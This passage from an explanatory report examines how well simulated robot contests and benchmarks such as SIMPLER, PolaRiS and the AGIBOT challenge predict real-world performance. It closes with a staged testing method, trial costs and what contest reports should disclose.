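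Later studies mostly concern robot arms that pick up and move objects. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on data from real robots. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, matched the objects' colours and textures, and adjusted the simulated arm until it moved like the real one. For six policies on three tasks, simulated and real results had an average correlation of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056.

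SIMPLER also predicted one policy's sensitivity to the robot arm's appearance before anyone had tested for it on a real robot. The policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded in simulation with the arm's original colouring, but succeeded 29% of the time with adjusted colouring. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than a rival policy's.

The choice of policies probably raised SIMPLER's correlation, because one of the six was from the very start of its training, and any reasonable simulator can separate a barely trained policy from a skilled one. Suppose policies' true success rates are around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each policy gets 20 real trials. Chance alone would typically shift each measured rate by about 11 points, so even a perfect simulator's results would have a correlation of only about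 0.67 with the measured rates. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation would be about 0.91.

SIMPLER did much worse in a later comparison. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, in three simulators and on a real arm. The researchers changed the lighting, the layout, the wording of instructions or the objects, and measured how well simulated results correlated with real ones for each kind of change. SIMPLER's correlation averaged 0.40, against 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. The robot and tasks differed from those in Li and colleagues' study, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it shows that a simulator's correlation may not hold for new policies and tasks.

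The comparison also contains real examples of what the invented simulators illustrate. SIMPLER put the right policy first when the wording of instructions changed, even though its correlation was only 0.09. REALM had a correlation of 0.67 when the lighting and image quality changed, but it put the wrong policy first. The real ranking is also uncertain because each policy had about 45 real trials per kind of change, so chance would typically shift the difference between two policies by about 10 points.

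In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated scenes from short videos of real rooms. They ran four policies in six matched pairs of real and simulated scenes, and the correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.90 and never fell below 0.81. They also tried LIBERO, an older simulated test that, like the Habitat contest, was too easy to distinguish good policies from poor ones. Nearly every policy scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, although the same policies ranged from poor to good on the real robot.

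Other simulators use a neural network to generate the next camera image instead of computing the physics. Jain and colleagues tried one that often generated false images when the robot touched an object, and it misranked the policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that a newer simulator's scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.99 with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The whole test took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

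| Study | Policies | Real trials | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 | 405 | 0.18, or 0.84 with new settings |
| Li and colleagues | 6 | Part of about 1,500 episodes | 0.92 |
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | 480 | 0.90 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 1,115 | 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | RoboArena's results | 0.99 |

A simulator can also be too pessimistic and still rank policies correctly. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success, but the MMRV was zero on both tasks. The study had only three policies, though, and a random ordering of three policies would be correct one time in six.

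The high correlations since 2024 are weaker evidence about contest winners than they seem. The policies in these studies had learned mainly from real data, so they had little chance to learn a simulator's errors, whereas contest entrants often train in the simulator that scores them. Jain and colleagues found that a little training on simulated scenes made the simulator predict real performance better, because the policies got used to how it looked, but that too much made it predict worse. *A Practical Recipe* similarly found that ten simulated demonstrations per task gave the best match with reality, and that with 20, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real ones less well than with none.

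### Contests with a real stage

A few contests now test their finalists on real robots. AGIBOT, a Shanghai robot maker, held one in 2026. Teams competed online in the company's simulator, Genie Sim, and the finalists then competed in Vienna with AGIBOT's G2 humanoid robot. AGIBOT's *Global Showdown* (2026) gives the simulated results, and The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026) gives the results of the final.

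| Team | Simulated round | Real-robot final |
|---|---|---|
| GreenVLA | 1st, 0.885 | 3rd, 33.19 |
| RP-VLA | 3rd, 0.847 | 2nd, 35.66 |
| PrismBot | Between 5th and 10th | 1st, 43.47 |

The top three teams in the final had finished in the opposite order in simulation. Their final scores give a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of about 9.5 points, nearly as large as the 10.3-point gap between first and third.

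The simulated round may still have been good at separating strong entrants from weak ones, since all three teams had already made the top ten in a contest that drew 526 teams across its two tracks. Ranking the strong entrants is harder, since second and fourth place in the simulated round were only 0.002 apart. The teams also had a month between the rounds to change their software, and the real tasks may have rewarded different skills. A fair test of the simulator would run the same software on the same tasks in both settings, for every finalist and a few entries that missed the cut.

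The result is still a reason to doubt the claim in *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), the paper describing the simulator, that its rankings predict real performance. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores across 22 combinations of robot and task. But it used versions of a single model, each trained for one task. It therefore shows that the simulator can predict which tasks will go badly, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict which team's policy is better.

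In the 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge, teams competed in a simulator to which the organisers had added lost observations and other faults, and the top three then played on real robot arms. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, by Liu, Günster and colleagues, reports that all three did considerably worse on the real arms. The organisers ranked teams only on the simulated results because they had to add a safety layer and help tune each team's software by hand for the real games, which would therefore have partly measured the organisers' own work.

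At ATEC 2025, 392 teams took part in online qualifiers and 13 reached an outdoor final in Hong Kong, where their robots sorted waste, watered plants and crossed a swaying bridge. TechNode reports that some of the best teams needed 10 or 20 tries to grasp an object. This shows that the real tasks were hard, but TechNode does not give the teams' online ranks, so readers can't tell whether the qualifiers had picked the right teams.

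Many contests still have no real-world stage. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes one of these, the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which scores robots entirely in simulation on activities such as cooking a meal. The challenge also gives partial credit, so a robot that meets four of a task's five goals scores 0.8, even if the unmet goal was to turn off the stove.

### Removing one condition at a time

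To find out why a contest winner does worse in the field, an evaluator can remove the contest's artificial conditions in stages, as in the earlier example of the intercepting drone. If engineers repair the policy partway through, they need to repeat the earlier stages.

Sensor data is a sensible place to start because it is cheap to collect and risks no equipment. Engineers can record the output of real sensors and measure how far the resulting estimates are from the truth. They should then add errors of the same size and pattern to the simulator and rerun the contest. Playing the recording to the policy is not enough, since the recording won't change when the policy turns left instead of right.

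The next step is to test the system on real hardware under the contest's original rules. Testing the hardware separately from the sensors can be useful here too. Jain and colleagues ran a real arm while feeding its policy simulated images, and found that the images caused more of the error than the physics did. The X-62A flights similarly used a real aircraft before real tracking sensors.

The evaluator can then restore whatever the contest rules excluded, such as bad weather, unfamiliar objects or the other hundred heroes. Rare situations should appear more often in the test than in the job, or there will be too few to measure. The evaluator can correct for this afterwards by weighting the results from each situation by how often it occurs in the job.

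The evaluator then pays people for each new weakness they find. Their best result gives a minimum for the policy's exploitability. That minimum means little unless the evaluator also reports how much time and access the testers had, because two people working for a week is a much weaker test than twenty working for three months. This stage can also help evaluate a system that has no opponents, since testers may think of unexpected conditions, such as wrapping a robot in gift paper.

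The last step is a limited field trial, with a comparison group where possible, as in the Swedish mammography study. Before it starts, the evaluator should write down what counts as success, how many trials to run and what would end the field trial early. This prevents people from choosing a flattering measure afterwards. Suppose a system is no better than what it replaces. If the evaluator checks five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing an improvement, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

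Testing can stop early. For example, a buyer who needs a 90% success rate has little reason to pay for the later stages if the policy's rate falls to 50% with realistic sensor errors.

### Software agents in real settings

Software agents can skip part of this sequence, because a test can use the same programs and websites as the job. It is harder to reproduce the length and open-endedness of real work, and the other people involved. Andon Labs' shops are among the most realistic tests so far, but each is a single run with a different model, so nobody can calculate how well scores on the simulated vending machine correlate with results in the shops.

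A better design would rotate several models through the same shop in random order, perhaps a month at a time, and run the same models in the simulation. Each model would inherit the previous one's stock and debts, so the evaluator would have to score the change in the shop's value rather than its bank balance. With five models and two turns each, the test would take ten months, and developers would probably have replaced all five models by the time it ended.

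A trial can include more tasks when each one is short. In 2025 the evaluator METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to save them time, but they took 19% longer when they could use them. The tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. The design is still useful because the developers needed to do the tasks anyway, and because METR recorded their expectations in advance and could show how wrong those expectations were.

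### What real tests cost

The main difficulty is the time that real trials take. An evaluator needs about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, by the usual statistical standard. At six minutes per trial, as in Kadian and colleagues' study, comparing two policies takes 40 hours of robot time, with a person watching. Many studies run far fewer trials, which leaves their results uncertain. For example, a policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

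Safety limits also change what evaluators measure. Kadian and colleagues ended any run with more than 40 collisions to protect the robot. The air hockey organisers' safety layer could change how a team's agent played. Such limits may hide a policy's worst failures or stop it from using a risky tactic that would have worked. Evaluators can partly address this by applying the same limits in the simulator and counting how often they take effect.

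Real tests are also hard to repeat. Lighting changes, parts wear out, and nobody can put a crumpled towel back exactly as it was. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which turns videos of real robots into simulated scenes, compared its rankings with real ones for only one task and three policies, because physically recreating more of its scenes would have been too difficult. Alternating between policies during testing helps, because a change in the light then affects all of them about equally.

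### What a contest report should disclose

Most contest organisers can't afford the full sequence of tests. They can still publish enough for others to judge how far a result is likely to carry over:

- which version of the system competed, and what its developers changed before any later test
- what information the system received, how accurate and how recent it was, and what its opponents received
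- how the rules differed from the full game or job
- who the opponents were, how long they had practised and what tools they could use
- the result of every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones
- how the organisers defined success, including any partial credit or penalties for damage
- how the same policies performed in real conditions, with the number of trials, the correlation, the MMRV and the real score of the simulated winner, or a plain statement that nobody has tested this
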